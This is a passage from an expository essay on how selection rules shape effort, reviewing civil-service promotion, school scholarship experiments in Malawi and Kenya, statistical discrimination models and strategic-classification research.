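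Bertrand and colleagues find this group's improvement compelling, but it is not statistically distinguishable from that of the oldest entrants (p = 0.31). The oldest entrants' ratings rose by 0.24 points (standard error 0.19), although the reform had not opened the top scale to them. On honesty, they improved more than this group did. Something other than the chance of promotion may therefore have changed for late entrants in general.

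Suspension records offer another check, because they cover the same officers before and after 1998. Officers who had joined late were more likely to be suspended before the reform, and afterwards their risk fell relative to that of early entrants. A change in who joined cannot explain this fall. However, the fall is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and fewer than one officer in a hundred is under suspension in a given year. Politicians may also suspend an officer for refusing to go along with corruption.

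Other evidence does not depend on an officer's own age. The service assigns recruits to states almost at random, so some officers join with more younger colleagues, who will still be competing for the top posts after those officers retire. Each additional younger colleague lowered an officer's effectiveness rating by 0.036 points, and the effect was weaker among officers recruited after the reform. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that younger colleagues could affect an officer in other ways. Still, incentives could explain both this result and the change in suspensions, while a simple difference in ability between early and late entrants could not. Incentives do not explain why the oldest entrants' ratings for honesty improved.

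Governments adopted promotion rules based on years of service to prevent ministers from rewarding their favourites, but these rules also rule out the obvious remedy of promoting good officers faster. Anyone can check how long an officer has served, so a government can keep a promise to promote by seniority much more easily than a promise to promote by merit, even though seniority gives officers no reason to work harder.

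### Who applies when rewards rise

In a contest between candidates of unequal ability, a larger prize can restore lost effort without making selection less accurate, as long as the same people compete. But a firm that offers larger rewards will attract different applicants. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis (2025), in *Incentives and Selection*, show that these applicants may be less skilled on average, even when skilled workers gain more from the larger rewards.

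In their model, people apply if the job is worth more to them than their best alternative. The firm gives applicants a test that skilled people are more likely to pass, then hires at random from those who pass. A change in pay improves the mix of people hired if it raises the number of skilled applicants by a larger percentage than the number of less skilled ones. For example, adding 20 skilled applicants to 100 and 90 less skilled ones to 900 improves the mix, even though most of the new applicants are less skilled, because the skilled group grows by 20 per cent and the less skilled group by only 10 per cent.

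Castro-Pires and Georgiadis illustrate the opposite case in an earlier version of the paper. They suppose that steeper incentives raise the value of a job from 2 to 3 for skilled workers and from 0.6 to 1.2 for less skilled ones. Alternatives are worth an average of 2 for skilled workers and 1 for less skilled ones, and in both groups good alternatives are rarer than poor ones. The table applies their figures to 1,000 people of each type and adds a test that 80 per cent of skilled applicants and 40 per cent of less skilled applicants pass.

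| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants | 632 | 777 | +23% |
| Less skilled applicants | 451 | 699 | +55% |
| Share of all applicants who pass the test | 63.3% | 61.1% | −2.2 points |
| Skilled share of those hired | 73.7% | 69.0% | −4.7 points |

Skilled workers gain more from the new terms, but most of those the job could attract had already applied. The rest have good alternatives, and few of them now apply. Many more of the less skilled workers were close to applying, and now do.

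Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that, for any strengthening of incentives that makes both types of worker better off, some pattern of outside options would worsen the mix of workers. Their proof does not show that this harm is common. In the best-known case, productivity rose by 44 per cent when the windshield-repair firm Safelite switched from hourly wages to piece rates. About half of the gain came from a more productive workforce, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* (2025). Castro-Pires and Georgiadis cite studies from elsewhere with mixed results, in which higher financial rewards attracted better civil servants in Mexico, made no difference to the quality of informal workers in Malawi and attracted worse health promoters in Uganda.

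An employer can avoid the problem by making the job better for skilled workers and no better for the rest, for example by raising commission and cutting basic pay. But she needs to know a good deal about her workers to get the terms right, and those who expect to lose may resist. Checking the result is easier, because in the model the mix of applicants improves exactly when a larger share of them passes the test. This check works only if she keeps the test unchanged. If she raises the pass mark because many more people apply, the pass rate can fall even though the mix has improved.

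## What happened when schools rewarded only top students

When a firm changes its rewards, it also changes who applies, so it is hard to tell how much harder the same people work. Schools allow a cleaner test because the pupils are already enrolled. In Malawi, Berry, Kim and Son (2021, *When Student Incentives Don't Work*) varied the selection rule itself. They offered the same prize to the top pupils overall in some classes and to the top pupils among those at a similar level in others. The remaining classes had no prize.

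### Two scholarships with the same prize

The experiment took place in the 2014–15 school year in Chimutu, a poor rural area near the capital, Lilongwe. It covered grades 5 to 8 in 31 primary schools, with 7,385 pupils by the paper's count. J-PAL's *Student Incentive Structures in Malawi*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, counts only the 7,342 who had an earlier exam score. The researchers randomised 118 school-grades, so all pupils in the same grade at the same school faced the same rule.

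- In 46 of them, a pupil won if she finished in the top 15 per cent of her grade across the whole area (the overall scholarship).
- In 42, the researchers put pupils into groups of 100 with similar earlier scores, and the top 15 in each group won (the grouped scholarship).
- In 30, nobody could win anything.

The prize was 4,500 kwacha, about $9.70, at a time when average income in Malawi was about $363 a year. Winners could take it in cash or as shoes, a school bag or a uniform. Every pupil, including those who could not win, received a note with her current rank in the area. Pupils had sat the earlier exams before the scholarships were announced, so nobody had a reason to do badly on purpose to be placed in a weaker group.

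The table gives each scholarship's effect compared with no scholarship, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Overall scholarship | Grouped scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, in standard deviations | −0.265 (0.135) | −0.045 (0.186) |
| The same, adjusted for pupils' backgrounds | −0.266 (0.146) | −0.126 (0.174) |
| Rank in the area, in percentage points | −7.4 (3.6) | −2.5 (4.7) |
| Motivation to study, on a scale from 1 to 5 | −0.071 (0.035) | −0.036 (0.039) |
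| Index of motivation, self-esteem, grit and conscientiousness | −0.137 (0.052) | −0.101 (0.055) |

The overall scholarship made pupils do worse than no scholarship would have. The estimated fall in scores is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation.

The grouped scholarship avoided this measured harm, but it did not raise scores. Both estimates for it are slightly negative, and the range of uncertainty around them includes a loss as large as that from the overall scholarship. We also can't be sure that grouping made the difference, because the two scholarships' effects on scores do not differ significantly (p = 0.21, or 0.34 after the adjustment). Mathematics is the only one of the six subjects in which they clearly differ (p = 0.008). The grouped scholarship also worsened attitudes,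 as measured by the index, about three-quarters as much as the overall one did.

### Results by chance of winning

Berry and colleagues also split pupils into fifths by their earlier scores.

| Earlier score | Overall scholarship | Grouped scholarship | Overall minus grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −0.310 (0.239) | 0.210 (0.336) | −0.521 (0.269) |
| Next fifth | −0.334 (0.212) | −0.062 (0.239) | −0.272 (0.173) |
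| Middle fifth | −0.350 (0.144) | −0.203 (0.159) | −0.147 (0.130) |
| Next fifth | −0.263 (0.119) | −0.121 (0.157) | −0.142 (0.153) |
| Highest fifth | −0.083 (0.195) | −0.314 (0.215) | 0.232 (0.176) |

The estimates suggest that everyone below the top fifth lost about the same amount, although the study describes the harm as concentrated among the weakest pupils. The loss of 0.26 standard deviations in the second-highest fifth is surprising, because many of these pupils started only a little below the cutoff for the prize and we would expect them to respond to it most.

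The last column is the best evidence for grouping. Pupils in the lowest fifth did about half a standard deviation better under the grouped scholarship than under the overall one, which is significant at the 10 per cent level. Pupils at the top did better under the overall scholarship, though not significantly. A strong pupil had a good chance of winning the overall scholarship, but under the grouped one she had to beat 85 others who were about as good as she was.

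Pupils who started in the top 15 per cent scored 0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations lower with the overall scholarship than without it, while all other pupils scored about 0.31 lower. An education ministry that tracked only the likely winners would have noticed almost no change, like the college in the example of the four applicants.

### Doing worse than with no prize at all

Discouragement, as the contest models describe it, cannot explain this loss. In those models, a candidate who gives up on a prize does as well as she would have with no prize on offer, which was the comparison group's situation. Since the others did worse than the comparison group, something must have made them less willing or less able to do what they would have done anyway.

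Berry and colleagues suggest that pupils learned from the scholarship that high marks were what mattered, and from the note with their rank how far they were from achieving them. Consistent with this, motivation scores fell by 0.09 points among the lower 85 per cent of pupils and hardly changed among the top 15 per cent. But when the researchers allow for changes in all four attitudes, the estimated loss in exam results shrinks by only 5 to 11 per cent, depending on how they measure it.

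Pupils' expectations don't fit the account well. According to J-PAL, about 40 per cent of pupils in both scholarship groups thought they were likely to win when they first heard of the scheme, and over 60 per cent thought so just before the final exam. Even among the lower 85 per cent, those competing for the overall scholarship were far more likely to expect a prize than pupils who had none to win, and few seem to have thought they had no chance. Some may have forgotten the rule, since the share of correct answers in a quiz about the scholarships fell from 92 to 64 per cent over the same period.

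These students also did not clearly study less. Attendance rose by about two percentage points under the overall scholarship. Reported study time fell by one hour a week from an average of about 15 hours, but this drop could easily be due to chance.

Pupils may instead have tried less hard, or been more nervous, in the exam itself. The grade 8 results weakly suggest this. Pupils in that grade sit a national exam that decides entry to secondary school, so they have good reason to try whether or not there is a scholarship. Their estimated loss was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 in grades 5 to 7, but both figures are too uncertain for us to be confident that they differ. If effort or nerves on exam day do explain the loss, pupils scored lower without knowing less.

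### Kenyan girls who gained with little chance of winning

The overall scholarship copied the design of an earlier one in western Kenya, which had much better results. Kremer, Miguel and Thornton (2009), in *Incentives to Learn*, studied 127 primary schools in two neighbouring districts, Busia and Teso. An aid organisation, ICS Africa, chose 64 of the schools at random and, in each district, offered a scholarship to the top 15 per cent of grade 6 girls in the chosen schools. One group of girls competed in 2001 and the next in 2002.

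Over half of the girls whose earlier scores were in the top quarter won, but hardly any in the lower half did. The table shows the effect on scores, in standard deviations, for the girls who competed in the first year.

| Earlier score | Chance of winning | Effect, both districts | Effect, Busia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 55% | 0.00 (0.13) | 0.08 (0.16) |
| Second quarter | 13% | 0.23 (0.10) | 0.29 (0.11) |
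| Third quarter | 5% | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.19 (0.13) |
| Bottom quarter | 3% | 0.12 (0.20) | 0.23 (0.30) |

Across both years, the scholarship raised girls' scores by 0.19 standard deviations (standard error 0.11). Most of the gain came from Busia, where the effect was 0.27 standard deviations. Adjusting for each school's past performance gave a more precise estimate for Busia of 0.25 (standard error 0.08).

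Kremer and colleagues conclude that girls with little chance of winning gained as well. They base this partly on a test that could not reject equal gains in all four quarters (p = 0.31), but the estimates are so noisy that the test would miss quite large differences. The gain for the bottom quarter could easily be due to chance.

The boys' results are better evidence because no boy could win. Boys in the bottom quarter in Busia still gained 0.33 standard deviations (standard error 0.13). For all Busia boys, the estimate ranges from 0.10 to 0.24 depending on which pupils are in the sample, and only the higher figure is clearly different from zero. The 2004 working paper reported sizeable gains for boys in general, but the published version finds them only in Busia.

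The difference of 0.46 standard deviations between the average effects in Kenya and Malawi is too large to put down to chance (the standard error is about 0.17). The Kenyan scheme was for girls, but that does not explain the difference, because girls in Malawi lost more than boys under the overall scholarship (0.38 against 0.25).

### Explanations for the difference

**Teachers.** In Busia, the scholarship raised teachers' attendance by 7 percentage points, which cut their absences by about half. One teacher said parents had begun to "ask teachers to work hard" so that their daughters could win. Better attendance helps the whole class, including the boys and the girls who will not win. Using a result from India, Kremer and colleagues estimate that it could explain slightly less than half of the girls' gain and about all of the boys'.

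In Malawi, where there were about 85 pupils to a teacher, pupils reported no change in how hard their teachers worked. But the researchers relied on pupils' opinions and did not check whether teachers were present, so they could have missed a change like the one found in Busia.

In Kenya, whole schools either had the scholarship or did not, whereas in Malawi all three groups could exist in the same school. A Malawian teacher who took several grades and began to attend more often would have helped pupils with and without a scholarship, and the comparison would not have shown this benefit. A pair of Israeli trials by Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy, which Kremer and colleagues describe, fits this pattern. Rewards raised the pass rate by 6 to 8 percentage points when the researchers randomised by school, but had no significant effect when they randomised by pupil. A hidden benefit of this sort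 could explain why the Malawian scholarships showed no gain, but it could not produce a loss.

**Other pupils.** A girl in Busia with no prospect of a prize might still have learned more because her classmates were working harder. Kremer and colleagues think this likely but cannot separate it from the effect of the teachers. In Malawi, competition could have reduced learning by making pupils less willing to help each other, but Berry and colleagues found no sign in a later survey that pupils were helping each other less.

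The Malawian pupils knew their rank and the Kenyan girls did not, which may have affected how reachable the prize looked. Berry and colleagues regard this as a key difference, but say that this is speculation. Knowing one's rank cannot explain the result on its own, because the comparison group knew theirs too. The harm would have to come from combining a rank with a distant target. The experiment could not test this separately, because every pupil offered the scholarship also knew their rank. The researchers also gave some pupils a second rank halfway through the year, but mistakes in calculating it spoiled that part of the study.

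The Kenyan award was worth $38.40 in total. For two years, it paid $6.40 a year for school fees and gave the winner's family $12.80 a year for school supplies. Berry and colleagues value it at $6.40, which covers only one year's fees, and call the Kenyan and Malawian awards comparable. The full Kenyan award was about a tenth of average annual income in Kenya, while the Malawian one was under 3 per cent of average income in Malawi. A small reward may change how pupils feel about an exam without making them, or their parents and teachers, do much more. I find this at least as plausible as the explanation based on ranks, though neither study tests it.

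Pupils who missed the final exam cannot explain why the results in Busia and Malawi differ, but they make the result in Teso uncertain. About 90 per cent of the Malawian sample sat the exam, and correcting for the rest puts the loss from the overall scholarship between 0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations. The same correction changes nothing in Busia. In Teso, lightning struck a school in June 2001 and killed seven pupils. Some people linked the disaster to ICS Africa, which was running another project at that school, and several schools left the study. In the first year, only 62 per cent of girls in Teso's scholarship schools took the exam, compared with 76 per cent in the other schools. The effect in Teso could be anything from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, which leaves one clear success in Kenya instead of two.

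### Rewards for reaching a fixed mark

When a reward goes only to the top 15 per cent, each pupil who wins it keeps another from winning. With a fixed pass mark, everyone can win, but the weakest pupils may still be unable to reach it. *The effect of financial rewards on students' achievement* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw, 2010) studied an experiment that offered money to first-year students at the University of Amsterdam who passed all their first-year requirements within a year. According to an early discussion paper on the experiment, the students were in economics and business and were randomly assigned to a group that could earn a large reward, a small one or none.

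On average, the money did not significantly change how many students passed or how many credits they earned. A later version of the paper attributes this to two effects that roughly cancel out. High-ability students earned more credits when the reward was larger, and low-ability students earned fewer. As in Malawi, the weaker students did worse than they would have with no reward, which the researchers put down to a loss of interest in the work for its own sake. In Kenya, by contrast, Kremer and colleagues asked pupils whether they preferred school activities to chores and games, and found no difference between schools with and without the scholarship.

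Berry and colleagues mention a Spanish university experiment with a clearer pattern. Pol Campos-Mercade and Erik Wengström rewarded students for reaching a set grade average, and only those whose earlier average was just below it responded. The models of pass-fail rules predict this response from candidates in a band below the bar.

Teachers also respond to a pass mark if it affects how others judge their school. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago's public schools after reforms in 1996 and 2002 gave each school a reason to raise the share of pupils who reached a set standard. Reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard varied by grade and year, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers gave more attention to pupils who were close to the current standard.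 The study was not a randomised experiment, but it shows why teachers' responses could help weak pupils in Busia and not those in Chicago. The whole class benefits when a teacher attends more often, whereas extra attention to some pupils leaves less for the others.

### Admission rules and study before applying

University admission is a much larger prize than $10 or $40, and pupils have years to prepare for it. Kremer and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that selecting students and motivating them can call for different admission rules. A university that chooses its own students would weight aptitude and achievement tests in whatever way best predicts how applicants will do. A national authority that also runs the schools might give achievement more weight, because pupils can raise their achievement by studying and their effort may help their classmates.

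They suggest this could help explain why many European countries rely more on achievement tests than the United States does, and why American pupils seem to work less hard at secondary school. The guess is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because American and European schools differ in so many other ways.

American merit scholarships show more directly how pupils respond before and after they apply. Georgia's HOPE scholarship pays college costs for students who get and keep good grades. Kremer and colleagues cite studies by Christopher Cornwell and others of what happened after it began. Average SAT scores among final-year pupils rose by almost 40 points. At college, students completed 2 per cent fewer credits, 12 per cent fewer of them finished a full course load, and enrolment in summer classes rose by 22 per cent. Students under a similar scheme in New Mexico got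 better grades but completed fewer credit hours. The college figures look like gaming, since a student can protect her average by taking fewer courses. The rise in SAT scores could come from study, test practice or a change in who took the test.

Comparing applicants to more and less competitive colleges would not show how competition affects effort, because ambitious pupils choose the more competitive ones. In *Incentives versus sorting in tournaments*, Leuven, Oosterbeek and colleagues (2011) let students in a microeconomics course choose between contests with low, medium and high prizes for the best exam score. Students in contests with higher prizes did better, but a comparison with a control group showed that the prizes had not caused the difference.

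Some places, such as Texas, guarantee university admission to the best pupils in each school. As with the grouped scholarship, pupils compete within smaller groups, but a school contains pupils of every level, so the weakest still face classmates far ahead of them. The Malawian groups were designed to remove that gap, yet they did not raise average scores. An admission guarantee may well be fairer to pupils at poor schools, but the Malawian results give no reason to expect it to make the average pupil study harder.

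### Direction, size and duration

Randomised experiments in Kenya and Malawi used nearly the same rule, but average scores moved in opposite directions, so the effect depends on more than the rule. Rewarding only top students can harm pupils who were never likely to win, but it can also help them if it brings their teachers to school. Neither experiment found that it helped the strongest pupils. The estimated effect was zero for the top quarter in Kenya and slightly negative for the top fifth in Malawi, although high-ability students in Amsterdam did gain.

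The sizes of the effects are much less certain. For the pupils with the least chance of winning, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.78 standard deviations to a gain of 0.16 in Malawi, and from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.51 among the Kenyan girls. The benefit of grouping is just as uncertain. If the true gap between the two Malawian scholarships is 0.22 standard deviations, as the unadjusted results suggest, an experiment would need about five times as many school-grades to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

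How long the effects last also varies. Among the Malawian pupils in grades 5 and 6, the loss from the overall scholarship fell from 0.46 standard deviations in the final exam to 0.24 nine months later, or 0.12 after adjusting for background. Neither later figure is precise enough to rule out a substantial loss, although J-PAL says the negative effects disappeared. In Busia, the first group of girls was still 0.24 standard deviations ahead a year after competing, when they could no longer win anything. In Amsterdam, the strong students' gains and the weak students' losses had both grown after three years.

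Each group of Kenyan girls competed only once, and the Malawian results come from the first year of the scholarships. The researchers in Malawi ran a second-year trial that included the grouped scholarship, but their 2021 paper does not report its results. Berry and colleagues point out that pupils who do not know their rank at first would learn it if the contest were repeated. A girl in Busia who worked hard in 2001 and finished far below the winners might have responded differently to a second contest.

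## How the losses build up over repeated rounds

A selection rule that costs candidates a little improvement each time can cost them much more if they face it year after year, because skill they did not gain in one round is also missing from the next. Suppose that a rule costs candidates d of improvement per round, compared with some better rule, and that a share r of any skill carries over to the following round. After n rounds the shortfall is

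d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

which approaches d/(1 − r). The table shows the shortfall when d is 0.1.

| Share carried over | After 1 round | After 7 rounds | After 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.00 | no limit |

At r = 0.9, the long-run shortfall is ten times the loss from a single round, and about half of it builds up in the first seven rounds. If the decision maker switched to the better rule after many rounds, nearly half of the shortfall would remain seven rounds later.

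The school experiments give only a vague idea of how large r is. In Malawi, the younger pupils' estimated loss roughly halved in nine months, which implies an r of about 0.4 a year. The girls in Busia kept almost all of their gain for a year, which implies an r close to 1. If the same loss recurred every year, the total would build up to less than twice the original loss with an r of 0.4, but to ten times with an r of 0.9.

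The calculation assumes that the same people face the rule in every round. This fits employees with annual reviews better than college applicants, who may improve less because of misdirected weights but usually apply only once. It also assumes that d stays the same however far behind candidates fall. If each unit of shortfall discouraged candidates, reducing their improvement in the next round by another 0.05, the long-run figure at r = 0.9 would double to 2.0. If each unit instead motivated them to improve by an extra 0.1, the long-run figure would halve to 0.5.

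### Low expectations that confirm themselves

Employers also change their standards according to what they expect of candidates. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how this can make low expectations self-fulfilling. In their model, employers choose workers for a demanding job. Only workers who have already invested in training can do it well, but employers cannot see who has trained and must rely on a test.

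In one version, trained workers either pass the test or get an unclear result, and untrained workers either fail or get an unclear result. For illustration, suppose that 75 per cent of trained workers and 25 per cent of untrained ones get an unclear result. The job is worth 0.8 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one.

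The employer then has to decide whether to be lenient and give the job to workers with unclear results. With these numbers, doing so benefits the employer only if more than half of all workers have trained.

| | Lenient employers | Strict employers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job for a trained worker | 100% | 25% |
| Chance of the job for an untrained worker | 25% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | 0.60 | 0.20 |
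| Workers who train | 60% | 20% |
| Employer's average profit per worker | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Worker's average benefit, net of training costs | 0.38 | 0.02 |

If employers expect 55 per cent of workers to train, they are lenient and 60 per cent do. If they expect 45 per cent, they are strict and only 20 per cent do, which seems to justify their caution. A 10-point difference in employers' expectations therefore leads to a 40-point difference in the percentage of workers who train. Unlike the shortfall in the formula, this gap persists after its original cause has gone.

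Workers and employers both do worse when employers are strict, but no single employer can fix this. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer among many would hardly affect their decision.

Coate and Loury use the model to explain how employers could come to hold two initially identical groups to different standards. They then ask what happens if the government requires employers to give both groups the demanding job at the same rate. This requirement can remove the difference or preserve it. Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the incentive to train disappears when the standard is very low as well as when it is very high.

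Suppose that employers are lenient towards a large majority, giving 70 per cent of them the job, and strict towards a minority that makes up 5 per cent of workers. Only 20 per cent of the minority has trained. If the government requires employers to hire both groups at the same rate, they have to accept every minority worker with an unclear result and half of those who fail. Many minority workers would then get the job without training, so training matters less to them and only 30 per cent train. The share rises in later rounds but settles at 40 per cent, which is twice the original figure but still too low for employers to remain lenient if the government dropped the requirement.

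A laboratory test gives some reason for optimism. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the requirement removes the difference. When the theory implied the bad outcome, participants invested more than it predicted.

It is less clear whether a group can escape low expectations by changing everyone's beliefs at once. According to *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), Kim and Loury found that this depends on the circumstances in a version of the model with overlapping generations. Past discrimination can also do lasting harm. In *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020), it affects what buyers infer from a seller's good ratings, so discrimination can continue even when the group has no second, better outcome to move to.

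### Competing with last year's winners

In Coate and Loury's model, employers can give the demanding job to as many workers as they like. When places are limited, however, one candidate's improvement raises the bar for the others. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, model this as a sequence of rounds. Candidates respond to the last bar they saw, and the decision maker then resets it so that the right number pass. The bar settles under certain conditions, including that scores contain enough luck. If scores are too precise, a small rise in the bar can make a candidate switch from working hard to giving up, and the bar may have no stable level.

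In *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, Yang and Zhu (2026) let the weights change as well as the bar. Recourse means that a rejected candidate can get a different decision by changing something about herself. Researchers usually study it for one person facing a fixed rule, but Yang and Zhu study what happens when everyone who was rejected tries to improve.

In each round of their model, the decision maker selects a fixed share of candidates and gives each feature a weight proportional to the selected candidates' average on it. The selected candidates therefore set both the bar and the direction in which others have to improve. A candidate who is Δ points below the bar can reach it at a cost of

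Δ²/(2‖w‖²),

where w lists the weights on the features she can change. If she is twice as far below the bar, reaching it costs four times as much. If all the weights in w are zero, nothing she does will help.

The rejected candidates improve, the decision maker calculates new weights and a new bar, and the process repeats. An example with fixed weights shows why these improvements may not change who wins. A and B compete for one place, and each candidate's score is her grade, which she can no longer change, plus her test mark out of 10. A has a grade of 6 and a mark of 7, while B has a grade of 4 and a mark of 5, so A wins by 13 to 9. B raises her mark to 10 and wins the next round by 14 to 13. A then raises hers to 10 and wins by 16 to 14. After adding 8 marks between them, they are back to the original result, and B cannot raise her mark any further.

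Yang and Zhu's simulation is similar but has many candidates. The candidates' college grades are fixed, but they can raise their scores on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, up to the maximum of 340. During the first 20 rounds, the rejected candidates raise their scores. Over the next 20, they improve more slowly because each extra point is much harder to gain near the maximum. The average score rises and then levels off, and the differences between candidates' scores eventually shrink.

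The simulation therefore does not show a growing gap in the feature that candidates can change. Yang and Zhu derive the lasting gap separately, for the case where the weight on every changeable feature has fallen to zero. Selection then depends only on fixed features, and differences in these remain. Each weight is proportional to the selected group's average, so the weights on changeable features can reach zero only if the decision maker measures features from a suitable zero point, such as the average of all candidates.

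Their claim that competition can widen the gap is weaker. They say this happens whenever the selected group's average moves further than the rejected group's, but the direction also matters. If the selected group's average falls from 10 to 8 while the other rises from 5 to 6, the selected group has moved further, but the gap has narrowed from 5 to 2. The model is a good reason to expect some gaps to persist, but not to expect them to grow in general.

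Following the winners may also lead people into work that does not suit them. *Don't follow the leader* (Livan, 2019) simulated 200 people choosing among 1,000 activities over 500 rounds. Each person's payoff depended on the value of the activity and their talent for it. People who were doing badly tended to switch, either copying someone ranked above them or picking an activity at random.

More copying raised the total payoff until about nine in ten switches were copies. But it increased inequality, and heavy copying left the bottom tenth worse off and made a person's rank a poorer guide to her ability. People in this simulation cannot learn from their own past choices, which probably makes copying look more harmful than it would be in practice.

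### Improvement that comes slowly or fades

Candidates in most models of selection improve as soon as they make an effort. In practice, someone who starts studying now may not reach the bar for several rounds, and she may decide that the wait is not worth it. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, measure how closely a candidate's skills match the decision maker's ideal on a scale from 0 to 1. She chooses an effort k at the start and then moves towards the ideal a little in every round. Her match x after t rounds satisfies

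1/x² − 1 = (1/x₀² − 1)/(1 + k)²ᵗ,

where x₀ is her starting match. More effort gets her to the bar sooner, and a place is worth less to her the longer she waits.

Suppose the bar is 0.8 and a place loses a third of its value with each round of delay. A candidate who starts with a match of 0.6 does best with an effort of about 0.32. She reaches the bar after roughly two rounds, when the place is worth 0.43 to her, so she gains 0.11 after subtracting her effort. A candidate who starts at 0.5 would lose by trying, whatever effort she chose. The table gives the lowest starting match at which trying is worthwhile.

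| Value of a place after one round's delay | Bar at 0.8 | Bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 67% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Delay thus discourages the weakest candidates even without competition. A decision maker who wants the most total improvement should lower the bar, because a high bar doesn't motivate people who won't wait to reach it. If starting matches are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best bar falls from about 0.80 in the first row of the table to 0.71 in the second. Even with the bar adjusted, total improvement drops by about two-thirds. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with a synthetic set of exam scores for 1,000 students.

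Slow improvement also makes cheating more attractive. In an extension of the model, candidates can fake their progress at the risk of being caught. With a high bar and no chance of detection, only those who start fairly close to the bar cheat, because they have less to fake. A high enough chance of detection stops everyone from cheating, but that chance must be higher when candidates are less patient.

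In another extension, candidates forget some of what they have learned, and their skills settle between their starting point and the ideal. Xie and colleagues show that nobody then chooses an effort above 0.35. A candidate who starts at 0.5 would never get beyond about 0.77, so a bar of 0.8 gives her no reason to make an effort. In the accumulation formula, forgetting limits the damage from a bad rule because past losses fade. In this extension it also does harm because it makes improvement less worthwhile.

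### Three meanings of welfare

Whether weaker incentives are a loss depends on whose welfare we count. The decision maker gains from the quality of the people she selects. Candidates' net benefit is the value of their chance of a place minus the burden of their effort. Other people may care about total improvement, including that of rejected candidates. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) uses much the same three measures for a school, its applicants and society.

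The earlier example of identical candidates shows how far these can diverge. A place is worth 1, there are places for a tenth of candidates, and effort x reduces a candidate's payoff by x². Suppose all effort is improvement.

| Rule | Winners' average effort | Candidates' average net benefit | Average effort, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-only rule | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| Threshold lottery, bar at 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.00 | 0.316 |
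| Threshold lottery, bar at 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.06 | 0.200 |
| Lottery with no bar | 0.000 | 0.10 | 0.000 |

The top-only rule and the lottery with a bar at 0.316 each rank first on one of the other two measures, but both leave candidates with no net benefit on average. Candidates do best when there is no bar, although nobody improves in that case.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, study a related conflict without a fixed number of places. Their decision maker wants accurate decisions about candidates as they are now, while society wants candidates to improve. They define candidates' welfare as not being underrated by the rule, rather than as net benefit. If the decision maker can use an accurate rule, that rule also protects welfare in this sense. Improvement is harder to combine with either accuracy or welfare, because it also depends on what candidates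 understand about the rule.

In one example, a company hires for a junior post, and an applicant with ability x is a good fit with probability 4x(1 − x). The fit is best at 0.5, since applicants above that level are overqualified. The company uses this formula to score applicants, so every score is accurate. All applicants start at 0.4, where the probability is 0.96. They know only that more ability would raise their score from there, and not that the score falls above 0.5. If changing ability by an amount d costs d², they move to 0.8, and the probability drops to 0.64. Applicants who knew the whole formula would have stopped at 0.48 and become slightly better suited to the job.

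Xie and Zhang prove that one rule is guaranteed to achieve all three aims, for any candidates and costs, only under two strict conditions. The decision maker must be able to use the true formula, and the formula must be simple enough for candidates to work out from what they know about their own position. When these conditions fail, the conflict is not always serious. In tests on income data from California, more improvement disadvantaged only the candidates whom the rule underrated. With German credit data, it also slightly reduced accuracy.

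### Effort that only changes rank

Economists who study contests have a good reason to doubt that weaker incentives are harmful, because extra effort cannot create more places when the number is fixed. Liu, Garg and Borgs prove that, when candidates differ in skill but find effort equally hard, everyone's chance of a place is the same after they have all worked for it as it was before. Candidates would all be better off if they could agree to do less, but anyone who did less alone would be less likely to get a place.

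A decision maker can reduce this pressure by making the ranking coarser. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (2026), Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues study national tests that report a band of ranks instead of each student's exact rank. They look for bands that leave no student worse off. Using bands gives some students better places and others worse ones, but it also changes how hard students work. A 2016 draft by Olszewski and Siegel explains that colleges match students to places less well when they know less about them, but students also put less effort into competing. Even a student who can expect a slightly worse place may therefore be better off.

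The argument is weaker when effort is harder for some candidates than for others. Sahoo and Wager show that effort can then change who gets in, rather than leaving everyone where they started. The change is not necessarily an improvement. Liu, Garg and Borgs find that when one group has better access to resources, making the rule more favourable to the school reduces the other group's chance of admission.

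It matters more whether the effort produces anything besides a place. If A and B gained their 8 extra marks by improving, both know more, even though B did not get the place, whereas if they gained them by gaming, they spent a lot of effort to end up where they began. Liu, Garg and Borgs assume that society benefits from higher scores for everyone, because higher test scores are correlated with higher productivity and economic growth. That correlation does not show that studying harder for a particular test makes anyone more productive, so a decision maker needs evidence about the kind of effort her own rule encourages.

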